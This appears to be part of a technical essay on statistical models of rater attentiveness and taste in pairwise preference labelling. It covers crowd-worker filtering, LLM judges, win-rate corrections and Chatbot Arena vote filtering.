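BoRaEM comes first on FaceAge, but only 0.2 points ahead of a model that ignores differences between raters. The gradient method fits the same formula and is practically as accurate, so BoRaEM's main advantage over it is speed. Before these tests, FaceAge's creators had already removed the worst workers, those who failed gold questions with large age gaps.

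The gain is larger on the Passage data, at 1.5 to 2 points, even though workers gave only about 19 labels each, compared with 61 on FaceAge. Crowd-BT performs best there. But Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, found the opposite order on a slightly different version of the data, which they call semi-synthetic. Kendall's tau was 0.375 for the temperature model, 0.354 for Crowd-BT and 0.340 for plain Bradley–Terry. Both papers found that modelling raters helps, but their results don't consistently favour one form.

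The gain may be modest because few of the workers were bad. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) tested 8,000 comparisons from the same collection for side bias and found only six biased annotators out of 346. An image dataset in the same paper was much worse, with one person who clicked left all 96 times.

To test the effect of more bad workers, Shejole and colleagues added artificial ones to FaceAge until they made up 44.4% of all workers. The artificial workers chose at random, always clicked on one side or always gave the wrong answer, and a final test mixed all three types. Plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated substantially. BoRaEM and the other temperature models held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT.

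These artificial workers suit the model unusually well, because the random and reversed ones behave the same way on every pair and so fit a fixed β exactly. Real careless raters may read the short answers and skip the long ones. The test therefore shows that BoRaEM can find spammers who fit its model, even when there are many of them. BoRaEM would probably fail if reversed workers formed a clear majority. The labels fit equally well when every score and every β changes sign, and starting all workers at β = 0.8 leads the algorithm to the solution that agrees with most workers.

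### When modelling raters pays

If an evaluator assigns raters to pairs at random, careless raters' guesses shrink the gaps between the scores, but plain Bradley–Terry still puts the systems in the right order once there are enough labels. A rater model then improves the order mainly by reducing noise. If careless raters judged some systems more often than others, the order can stay wrong even with more labels, and a rater model can correct it.

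The possible saving depends on how much the raters differ. For close pairs, the information in a label is proportional to η². An analyst who knew every η and weighted the labels accordingly would need only a fraction of the labels that equal weighting requires:

fraction = (average η)² / average of η²

In the running example this is 0.49/0.7, or 70%, so weighting saves 30% of the labels. If half of the raters had η = 0.8 and the other half η = 1, weighting would save only about 1%. This explains why the gains are small on cleaned or carefully screened data, where the worst raters have already been removed.

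Xie and colleagues prove a related result for the temperature model. If raters differ in sensitivity and the model is correct, estimating their sensitivities gives more precise scores than treating them as equal, given enough data. With few labels per rater, the extra parameters can make the scores worse. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues with 500 workers, none of them reversed, BoRaEM and Crowd-BT did worse than plain Bradley–Terry when the data were sparse, with as few as four labels per worker. Aczel and colleagues also found that BBQ did no better than the plain model on IHQ with few raters or few labels each, and that its lead grew as either number increased.

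Four labels per rater is too few, while 19 were enough for a gain on the Passage data and 33 for a large gain on IHQ. The required number also depends on the systems, since labels on closely matched systems contain little information about attention. A rater model is worth fitting when the raters are unscreened crowd workers, each provides a few dozen labels, and some pairs are lopsided. If five specialists are judging similar systems, plain Bradley–Terry will probably do just as well. Fitting both models takes seconds, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to look at the raters more closely.

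### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly have language models compare the answers, and these automated judges also differ in reliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues apply the temperature model to them in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), giving each judge its own sensitivity β. They argue that automated judges rarely choose the wrong answer deliberately but differ in how well they notice small differences, so a sensitivity suits them better than Crowd-BT's flips. As with human raters, the method estimates only relative sensitivity.

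A single judge can give thousands of labels, so judges' sensitivities are easier to estimate than crowd workers'. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as labels accumulate, and derive confidence intervals for the scores. In simulations with unequal judges, their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. The plain model's intervals contained it less often, and even less often with more data, because they narrowed around the wrong values. Because the simulations assigned judges to pairs at random, the plain model would still approach the right ranking, but it would get the size of the gaps between scores wrong.

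The benefits were uneven on real data. Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge answers from 20 chatbots in Chatbot Arena, and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.9955 for the judge-aware model and 0.9699 for the plain one. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the human ranking would produce the first figure. The second is lower than ten such swaps would produce, and ten is the most possible with 20 chatbots. On MT-Bench, which had only five models, both methods gave the same order.

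The judge-aware model also moved GPT-4 from third place to first in the Chatbot Arena ranking, which Xu and colleagues count in its favour. However, GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with almost identical confidence intervals, so the scores provide little evidence about which of the two should rank higher.

Xu and colleagues report narrower intervals as another benefit of the judge-aware model, with an average width of 0.264 on Chatbot Arena against 0.278 for the plain model. But the two models put their scores on different scales. The judge-aware scores span 1.31 from best to worst and the plain scores span 1.93, so the judge-aware intervals are about 40% wider relative to the span of the scores. They may reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they aren't more precise.

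A further test used 45 models and 18 judges. The researchers kept only some of the judges and comparisons, then checked how closely each method's results matched its own results on the full data. The judge-aware model always did at least as well, and its lead was largest with few judges or few labels. This again measures stability, because each method served as its own reference.

Xu and colleagues excluded one judge from the full fit because a sensitivity near zero made the calculation unstable. They fix the scale by making the logarithms of the sensitivities sum to zero, and zero has no finite logarithm. This constraint would also cause problems with the 30 coin tossers in the running example, whereas BBQ and BoRaEM can both include a rater who contributes no information.

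Language models used as judges may also share biases, such as a preference for long answers. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the fitted scores will be too high for systems that write them, and the judges that apply this preference most consistently will get the highest sensitivities. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the scores look more certain without correcting them. An evaluator can check for this bias by having people judge a sample of the same pairs.

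## Checking that a low attention score means carelessness

The raw win rate in the running example would still be 71% if the 30 coin tossers were instead people who read every pair and preferred the shorter answer. B's answer is shorter half of the time, so each of them would choose A about 10 times out of 20, as a coin tosser would. But every rater would now be attentive, so 71% would also be the true preference rate. An evaluator who mistook the 30 for careless raters and corrected the result to 80% would discard the opinions of 30% of the raters.

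This is the main objection to attention models. If a model gives all raters the same preference rate μ, it attributes every rater's shortfall from μ to inattention. For a rater whose own preference rate is μⱼ, the estimate comes out on average as

estimated η = η × (μⱼ − 1/2) / (μ − 1/2)

With μ = 80%, a fully attentive rater whose own rate is 50% gets a score of 0. Cai and Li argue that users share one μ if their prompts come from the same distribution, which is plausible for prompts on similar topics. Their argument covers differences in what users ask about but not differences in taste, because in their formula every attentive user chooses like a random member of the population.

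### Telling careful readers from coin tossers

Other evidence can show who the 30 raters are, which the tallies can't. The table assumes that attentive raters change their minds on 5% of repeat items and pass 98% of gold questions, and that raters with a shared taste split 80 to 20 on each pair.

| Who the 30 raters are | Choices of A | Same choice on a repeat | Agreement with each other | Gold questions passed |
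|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Readers who share a taste | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |
| Readers with 30 different tastes | 50% | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| Readers who see no difference between A and B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 98% |

Repeat items are the simplest test. With five repeats of each item, a rater with firm opinions has a 98% chance of making the same choice at least four times, compared with 19% for a rater who chooses at random. The test fails for raters who find every pair a toss-up, because their choices vary as much as random ones. Gold questions identify these raters, as does a tie button, which they have a reason to use.

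If a reward model chose the gold questions, their "right" answers reflect the majority's taste, and careful raters with different tastes may fail some of them. The evaluator should keep only questions on which taste hardly matters, such as whether an answer gets a date wrong.

Consistency across related pairs also helps show whether a rater is careless. If a rater compares all three pairings of three answers to one prompt, random clicking produces a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time, whereas a fixed ranking never does. Over ten prompts, a rater who clicks at random has only a 6% chance of avoiding loops. This check takes 30 comparisons, which is more than the whole job in the running example.

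A quicker check is to look for a feature of the answers, such as length, that predicts the rater's choices. A rater who tosses a coin will pick the shorter answer in at least 17 of 20 pairs about once in 800 sets of 20. An analyst who tests ten features on 30 such raters, in both directions (shorter and longer, for example), should still expect roughly one pattern this strong by chance, so any pattern needs confirming on new pairs. Even a confirmed pattern doesn't show that the rater read the answers, because a rater can pick the shorter one every time without reading either.

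If the 30 raters share a taste, they will agree with each other. On a pair that all 30 judge, raters who choose at random split about 15 to 15, while raters who share a taste split about 24 to 6. If the analyst forms the group by looking for people who agree, their agreement is not evidence of a shared taste, because some raters who choose at random will match by chance. The analyst can avoid this by forming the group from one half of the pairs and measuring agreement on the other half.

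Response times are most useful when compared with the length of the answers. Raters who read the answers take longer over long ones, while someone who leaves the page open to appear diligent probably won't vary the delay with the word count. Response times that rise with length therefore suggest that a rater is reading, but the rater may still not know which answer is right.

### Four causes of a low score

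A low score can come from carelessness, lack of expertise, a different taste or misunderstood instructions, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Gold questions | Repeat items | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Passes about half | Matches about half | Give the labels little weight, and warn or replace the rater |
| Lack of expertise | Passes easy ones, fails hard ones | Matches on easy pairs | Assign other subjects, or provide reference material |
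| Different taste | Passes | Matches | Keep the labels |
| Misunderstood instructions | Fails the same kind repeatedly | Matches | Rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again |

Expertise varies by subject. Suppose half of a rater's pairs are about cooking and half about code, and the rater judges the cooking pairs well but guesses on the code. With μ = 80% for both subjects, the rater chooses A 65% of the time and gets an η of 0.5, although η would be 1 for cooking alone and 0 for code alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistical problems, makes this criticism of models that give each annotator one reliability parameter for all contexts. Separate scores for each subject would solve the problem but need many more labels, so it is quicker to compare the rater's accuracy on gold questions by subject.

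Misunderstanding is the hardest cause to detect, because the rater may be careful and consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training on preference labels with a reward model.) Each might repeat their own choices perfectly and still disagree with the others because of the instructions. A company that responded by training a separate reward model for each annotator would be solving the wrong problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest comparing how groups respond to the same items, or asking annotators how they interpret the criteria.

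A rater can read carefully and still have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many survey respondents gave essentially random answers when asked the same question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is more likely with questions about values than with pairs that clearly differ in quality. They recommend giving such answers little or no weight, just like careless clicks. But many people form a view on the spot, and if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that weak preference. Asking the same question in different words helps to show whether the choice depends on the answers or on the phrasing.

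Dropping inconsistent raters can change the results a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters from existing human-feedback data, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These figures show that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction rather than just adding noise, but not that the remaining verdicts are closer to what the population thinks.

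A rater's state may also change during the job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes such changes as an alternative explanation for patterns in the labels, and notes that datasets rarely record the rater's state or what the rater saw earlier. Someone who reads the first ten of twenty pairs and then tires gets the same overall η as someone who reads every other pair. Comparing early labels with late ones distinguishes these two raters, if the platform stored the order.

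### How much people really disagree

The objection matters only if sizeable groups of careful raters hold different preferences. Some of the best evidence on this comes from HUMAINE, the study whose data Aczel and colleagues used to test BBQ. For that study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, where all three work. Prolific sells access to raters, so it benefits if evaluators decide they need carefully balanced samples.

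The participants compared 28 language models. Each person chose a topic and held a conversation of at least three turns, sending every message to two anonymous models at once. They then chose a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as task performance. The researchers recruited for 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country, and collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons in each group. A language model monitored the conversations for low-effort messages. Participants had to leave after three warnings, and fewer than 1.6% did. The monitor checked what people typed but not whether they read the answers before voting.

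Petrova and colleagues found that people's preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so chance accounts for some of this movement. But because the groups were of similar size, chance should have moved the ranks about as much for politics and ethnicity, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect of age.

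Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% in the youngest group. On task performance, the share of ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest. This could distort an attention model's estimates if the interface had no tie button and people broke ties at random. Fully attentive raters would then get an η of 0.68 on task performance in the youngest group and 0.61 in the oldest, measured against the choices of raters who saw a difference. The older group would look less careful because more of its members saw no difference.

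The company's later report, *The State of HUMAINE*, covers data to June 2026. Prolific's researchers used measured features of the conversations to try to predict which of two models a person would choose. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Mixture models, which sort raters into hidden classes with different preferences, did not improve accuracy, and an automated judge given the rater's past reasoning changed it by only about a percentage point.

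A mixture model should find large groups with opposite tastes if they exist, so this result counts against the objection. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the 23,707 people in the dataset made just one comparison, and only about 10% made five or more. A mixture model can hardly assign someone to a class from a single comparison.

The remaining 34% doesn't measure carelessness either. If inattention were the only obstacle, a perfect predictor would be limited to 66% only if average attentiveness were 0.32, which is implausibly low for people who had just held a multi-turn conversation. Prolific says the gap could come from real signal that its methods miss or from variation within each person. Distinguishing between these requires showing the same people the same comparisons twice, which Prolific had not yet done.

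Prolific also reports that demographics explain only about 1% of the variation in how individuals judge. This is consistent with the large shifts in rank by age, because a group can lean slightly towards one model without its members being predictable. If 53% of one group and 47% of another prefer a model, knowing a person's group barely helps predict their vote, but over thousands of votes the difference can move the model several places when scores are close. The 1% figure describes only how much people wrote in optional comments, though Prolific found a similarly weak link between demographics and how people weighed the separate qualities.

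Disagreement may also come from the task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in two formats, with two students judging each pair. The students rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair and marked how much better it was.

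Neither format produced clearly better agreement, but the pairs that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in each. The overlap between the two sets of pairs was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets, and disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items.

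Two annotators per pair provide only weak evidence for that conclusion. Even if some pairs were always ambiguous, two people would often agree on them by chance, so the overlap could never get close to 1. Chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

The same student expressed the same preference (A, B or neither) in both formats 60% of the time, while two different students agreed 59% of the time when choosing between answers directly. After correction for chance agreement, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other (0.50 versus 0.40). A repeat item should therefore keep the original format, because a careful rater may otherwise appear inconsistent only because the question has changed.

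### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers who treat disagreement as noise assume that each comparison has one right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a single true preference for every pair, along with a table of each annotator's error rates. It averages each annotator's rates of correct labels to get a reliability score, and drops pairs whose estimated true preference is a tie because the training step needs a winner. Assuming one right answer is sensible when the question is whether code runs or a dose is safe, because a minority that prefers the dangerous dose is mistaken even if its members read carefully.

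The opposite position is based on questions that have no right answer. *Judging with Confidence* points out that qualified annotators disagree partly because they define problems differently, interpret evidence differently and apply different values. Keeping only the majority's choice erases the minority's view. *PEBS* (2026) adds that a reward model fitted to pooled labels describes an average rater who matches no actual person. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that wrong assumptions about how annotators choose can produce badly tuned models, and suggests that annotators with diverse viewpoints could cause this kind of problem.

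Filters designed for the first kind of question can do damage when applied to the second. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on two datasets where earlier researchers had used several kinds of check to identify spammers. In one dataset, 123 people rated the harmfulness of 350 items. In the other, 207 crowd workers answered 16 questions about their work. One filter was MACE, the method that allows for random labelling, and the other two relied wholly or partly on agreement between raters.

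The filters often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups, but at best the filters improved the separation of spammers from genuine raters only while removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%. When they removed more than about 5%, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters.

The spammers' behaviour explains much of this. Most spammers gave answers with about the same spread as everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, such as "no" to every question, so they were less random than careful raters. The filters did well on artificial spammers who clicked at random, as the coin-flip model assumes, but mostly did badly on those who always gave the most common answer.

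Both datasets used rating scales, whereas in pairwise labelling with randomised sides, a fixed habit such as clicking left does produce an even split between A and B. Two datasets are also a small sample, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge. Their advice still seems right for preference labels. They recommend removing few people based on their labels alone, and using time spent and test questions as additional evidence.

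Whether to remove disagreement between raters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Minority labels on factual accuracy are errors whatever caused them, but a measure of overall preference should include labels from a careful minority and give less weight only to careless ones. Many prompts involve both, since a rater may weigh a small factual error against a clearer explanation.

### Models with separate taste and attention

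A model can give taste and attention their own parameters. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, do this by assuming that each group of raters has its own right answer for each item. For a choice between A and B, their model becomes

P(label = A) = θ × T + (1 − θ) × ξ

T is 1 if the rater's group prefers A on that pair and 0 if it prefers B. The rater reports the group's preference with probability θ, which represents attentiveness. Otherwise the rater follows a personal habit and picks A with probability ξ. A rater who agrees with their own minority group but disagrees with the majority therefore still has a high θ.

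Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them from a minority group, and varied the amount of spam and the share of items on which the groups disagreed. NUTMEG's estimates of the annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes one right answer for everyone. On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels better predicted how each demographic group rated politeness, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness, possibly because people disagreed as much within groups as between them.

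Disagreement within a group is a serious problem for preference labels. NUTMEG treats it as carelessness, as Gupta and Narayanan's flipping model does, so the 70 attentive raters in the running example would again score only about 0.6. Replacing the group's single answer with a preference rate avoids this. For many systems, the combined formula could be

P(i over j) = η σ(d + u) + (1 − η) × 1/2

Here d is the overall score difference and u is the adjustment for the rater's group. Neither BBQ nor the HUMAINE analysis fitted η and u together. BBQ includes η but not u, and the HUMAINE analysis adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics but has no η for individual raters.

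PEBS adjusts the reward scores for each rater, using a personal scale and offset. It estimates these by partial pooling, which pulls the values for raters with few labels towards the average. A personal scale can show that someone responds weakly to the shared scores, but it can't represent someone who values different qualities.

Separating taste from attention takes more data than measuring either alone. The evaluator needs to know which rater gave each label and which group the rater belongs to. Ivey and colleagues suggest that software could infer the groups from behaviour, but they didn't test this. Careless raters who share a habit could be grouped together, and their habit could then be mistaken for a shared taste.

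Raters from each group also have to judge the same pairs. If five raters drawn at random from the 100 judge each pair, 16% of the pairs get no label from the 30, and fewer than half get at least two, the minimum for checking whether members of that group agree. In NUTMEG's simulations, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%.

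Each group needs an anchor for the same reason a single population does. Experts who share the majority's taste can't anchor the minority's rate, so the best anchors are gold questions that both groups answer the same way.

### A checking procedure

After fitting an attention model, an evaluator can begin by simulating data from it. The software uses the fitted parameters to generate a new label for each combination of rater and pair in the real data, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real data look unlike the simulations in some respect, the model does not capture that aspect of them.

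The first check compares the spread of choices between raters in the data with the spread the model produces. In the running example, a model with a single η for everyone would produce far too little spread. A model with 70 readers and 30 coin tossers would pass, but it would also pass if the 30 were careful readers with their own taste, because both kinds of rater would produce the same tallies.

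The evaluator should therefore also compare something that the tallies don't determine, such as agreement among the low scorers. When 30 simulated coin tossers all judge the same 20 pairs, they agree with each other between 49% and 51% of the time in nearly every run. Agreement of 68% among the 30 real low scorers would rule out coin tossing. The evaluator could also compare the share of left-hand clicks and the difference between early and late labels in the same way.

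For the next check, the evaluator holds out a few labels from each rater, fits one model with shared preferences and another with group preferences to the rest, and compares the probabilities the two models gave to the held-out labels. The usual measure is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. For coin tossers it can't fall below 0.69 on average. For the 30 readers with a shared taste, a model with their group's true preferences would reach 0.50. If each rater has given only a few labels, a group model that does no better than the shared one is weak evidence against a separate taste.

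Repeated items test the scores directly. The self-agreement formula predicts how often a rater with a given η should repeat a choice, and raters with scores near 0 should do so about half of the time. If the 30 lowest scorers have five repeats each, their combined rate has a standard error of about 4 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 50% from 95%. Low scorers who nearly always repeat their choices are likely to have a different taste, a different reading of the instructions or a fixed habit, and gold questions can help tell these apart.

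Finally, the evaluator should check whether low scores cluster by demographic group or language. HUMAINE's results make age an obvious place to start. If 40 of the 100 raters are over 55, about 12 of them would be among the 30 lowest scorers by chance, give or take 2 or 3. Finding 20 would call for an explanation. The group may have different tastes. People working in a second language may struggle with the instructions or miss differences in tone, and a group that was recruited through a poorly run channel may really be careless. If members of the group pass gold questions and repeat their choices as often as everyone else, the evaluator should keep their labels and refit the model with a separate preference rate for them.

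## Correcting win rates and leaderboards

An evaluator who knows the raters' average attentiveness, written η̄, can correct a raw win rate by turning the coin-flip formula around:

μ̂ = 1/2 + (raw rate − 1/2) / η̄

Here μ̂ is the estimated true preference rate. In the running example, the raw rate is 71% and η̄, estimated from gold questions or another anchor, is 0.7, so μ̂ is 0.5 + 0.21/0.7, or 80%.

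Leaderboards often use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A win rate of p therefore corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). If A beats B 71% of the time, it leads by 156 points, and at 80% it leads by 241.

Epidemiologists know a more general version as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a paper of 1978. A medical test misses some cases and wrongly flags some healthy people, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are ill. Let q₁ be the test's accuracy on people who are ill and q₀ its accuracy on people who are healthy. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in a few lines,

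true share = (observed share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A coin-flip rater reports their own preference with probability (1 + η)/2, whichever answer they prefer. Substituting this for both q₁ and q₀ makes the denominator η and gives the formula for μ̂.

The corrected win rate can exceed 100%. For example, a raw rate of 90% with η̄ = 0.7 gives 107%, because the expected raw rate can't exceed 85% at that η̄. Chance may explain a small excess, but a large one means that the estimate of η̄ is too low or that the coin-flip model is wrong.

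### What the correction costs

Correcting the rate removes a bias but adds noise. The standard errors below are for the running example, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Raw rate, treating the 2,000 labels as independent | 1.0 |
| Raw rate, grouping the labels by rater | 1.7 |
| Corrected rate, with η̄ known exactly | 2.4 |
| Corrected rate, with η̄ from five gold questions each for another 100 raters | 3.3 |
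| Corrected rate, with η̄ from five gold questions each for the same 100 raters | 1.8 |

The first figure is too small because the 20 labels from one rater are not independent. Another sample of 100 raters from the same pool might contain 25 coin tossers or 35, and each of them would affect 20 labels at once. Dividing by 0.7 then raises the error from 1.7 to 2.4 points and increases the lead by the same factor.

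Uncertainty about η̄ usually adds to this, as in the fourth row. Testing the same people who supplied the labels gives a more accurate result, because two errors partly cancel. If the sample includes 35 coin tossers, the raw rate falls to 69.5%, but average attentiveness also falls to 0.65. Dividing the raw lead over 50% by attentiveness, 0.195/0.65, still gives a lead of 30 points. The last two rows assume gold questions that attentive raters pass exactly 98% of the time. Five expert checks per rater, with the 68% agreement rate from the earlier example, would leave an error of about 5 points even if the same raters were tested.

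A bootstrap accounts for the cancellation automatically. The evaluator draws 100 raters with replacement from the original 100, keeps all of each rater's labels and test answers, recomputes η̄ and μ̂, and repeats this a few thousand times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a similar bootstrap to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, according to GPT-5.4. Each of its 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, and also redrew the model's two accuracy rates, which were estimated from only 164 checked pairs. An evaluator who estimated the 98% pass rate from a small trial should redraw it in the same way.

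Correction isn't always worthwhile. If η̄ is known, dividing by it multiplies A's lead and its standard error by the same factor, so an inconclusive comparison stays inconclusive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a result from epidemiology that correction can increase mean squared error. It does so here when the systems are close. With a true rate of 52%, the raw rate is typically off by 1.3 points and the corrected rate by 1.6, even if η̄ is exact. When the true rate is above about 54%, the corrected rate is more accurate.

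### Dropping, weighting or keeping raters

Instead of correcting for careless raters, an evaluator can drop them or give them less weight. One way to compare these choices is to count how many fully attentive raters would give an equally precise estimate. If every rater supplies the same number of labels and a rater with attentiveness η gets weight w,

effective number of raters = (sum of wη)² / (sum of w²)

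Suppose 50 raters have η = 1 and another 50 have a lower η.

| Second group's η | True rate | Drop the second group | Equal weights | Weights proportional to η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | near 50% | 50 | 56 | 62.5 |
| 0.2 | near 50% | 50 | 36 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 50 | 46 | 58 |

The formula is approximate and works best when the win rate is near 50%, where every rater's labels have about the same variance. At 80%, attentive raters' labels vary less than careless raters' labels, and the last row accounts for this. Dropping the half-attentive raters works better than treating them the same as attentive ones at 80%, but not near 50%.

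Weighting performs best in all three rows, which supports Aczel and colleagues' case for letting partly reliable raters contribute. Its advantage over dropping is only 4% when the second group is nearly random. The table's figures are also calculated as if the evaluator knew every η. With five gold questions, the standard error on one rater's η can be as high as 0.5, and weights that noisy can cancel the gain from weighting. Sorting raters into two or three broad groups, or pulling each estimate towards the average, is safer.

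When labels are weighted, the correction has to use the average of η under the same weights. With weights of 1 and 0.5 for the two groups in the last row, the weighted average of η is 0.83 and the weighted raw rate is 75%, so the corrected rate is 80%. Using the unweighted average of 0.75 would give 83%.

Evaluators also have to base weights and exclusions on data other than the votes they are correcting. Suppose all 100 raters are attentive, their true rate of choosing A is 71%, and the evaluator drops anyone who chose A fewer than 13 times out of 20, a sensible cutoff for spotting coin tossers in the running example. This would remove about 20 careful raters and raise A's rate to 75%, although the original rate needed no correction. Gold questions, repeat items or the rater's labels on other systems avoid this circularity.

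### When uneven carelessness reverses a ranking

A ranking can be wrong if careless raters judge some systems more often than others. Suppose systems A and B are never compared with each other, but both are compared with a third, C. Attentive raters prefer A to C 70% of the time and B to C 65% of the time. If B's raters are fully attentive but A's have η = 0.5, A's raw win rate is 60% and A ranks below B. On the Elo scale, A's true lead of 40 points becomes a deficit of 37. With 1,000 labels for each comparison, B's apparent lead of 5 percentage points in win rate is more than twice its standard error.

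Dividing both systems' leads by the average attentiveness, 0.75, doesn't help. It gives A 63% and B 70%, which widens the gap in the wrong direction. The evaluator should either estimate a separate η̄ for each system's labels or have the same raters judge both systems. A would keep its rank as long as its raters' η stayed above 0.75.

This can affect a public leaderboard because its voters change from month to month. Chatbot Arena's voters are what *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) calls "a large and changing public", and the platform changes how often it shows each model as others arrive and retire. A model that collects most of its votes during a burst of publicity may be judged by different people than one that collects them in a quiet month. It is unknown whether the two groups' attentiveness differs enough to matter.

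### Apathetic votes in Chatbot Arena

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much careless voting could change model ranks. They took 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced a share with random labels to simulate apathetic voters. They tracked three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st. With 1%, only Mistral-7b-instruct moved of the three, by two places.

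One model rose and another fell by the same amount, so the likely cause is noise among models with similar scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, and Zhao and colleagues note that how often a model appears affects how easily its rank moves. The experiment spread the random votes across the data, so it didn't test the uneven carelessness that can reverse a ranking permanently. It also doesn't show how many Arena votes were careless, which Zhao and colleagues say they had no way to estimate.

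Zhao and colleagues also separate apathetic votes from arbitrary ones, which come from people who try to judge two answers to an open-ended question but see little difference in quality between them. In their own small study, four committed computer science students with unlimited time rated essays from four models on five qualities, and even their agreement never rose above 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are worth keeping because they show that the models perform about equally well. To find apathetic visitors, they suggest comparing whole rankings, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

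At the time, Arena's checks mainly targeted bots and manipulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists detection of malicious users, a reCAPTCHA test, limits on votes per IP address and removal of duplicate prompts. Some of these were easy to get around. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to submit 100 prompts and vote on the answers, choosing "tie" each time to avoid distorting the scores.

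### How Arena filters votes in 2026

The site, now called Arena, has added a filter for careless visitors. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has removed votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns", meaning people whose votes are arbitrary and don't reflect the quality of the responses. The entry doesn't specify the statistical test or the share of votes removed. In January 2026 Arena began to apply its filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings barely changed, though scores based on few votes could move more.

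Other filters remove votes for reasons unrelated to attention. Capping samples from the most repeated prompts cuts about 10% of submitted votes, and another filter flags fewer than 4% for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity. Arena's *FAQ* says votes count only if visitors cast them before seeing the models' names.

A filter on voting patterns can't reliably separate careless voters from attentive ones when each person votes only a few times. Suppose a visitor votes on five pairs that attentive people split 80 to 20. Someone voting at random has a 50% chance of siding with the minority at least three times, compared with 6% for an attentive visitor. If one visitor in ten votes at random, a filter that removes everyone with three or more minority votes catches half of the random voters, but about half of the people it removes are attentive. With 50 votes per person, the two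 groups' shares of minority votes would hardly overlap.

Arena now also collects votes from direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these chats into comparisons between two random models, and it has counted the resulting votes since May. These visitors came to get an answer rather than to compare models, but those who are indifferent can skip the vote instead of clicking at random. Arena still found that they favoured the answer on the left. It also found an advantage for models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now includes a term for each bias in its Bradley–Terry fit. Like the side term described earlier, this removes the average lean to the left but gives every vote the same weight, whether or not the voter read the answers.

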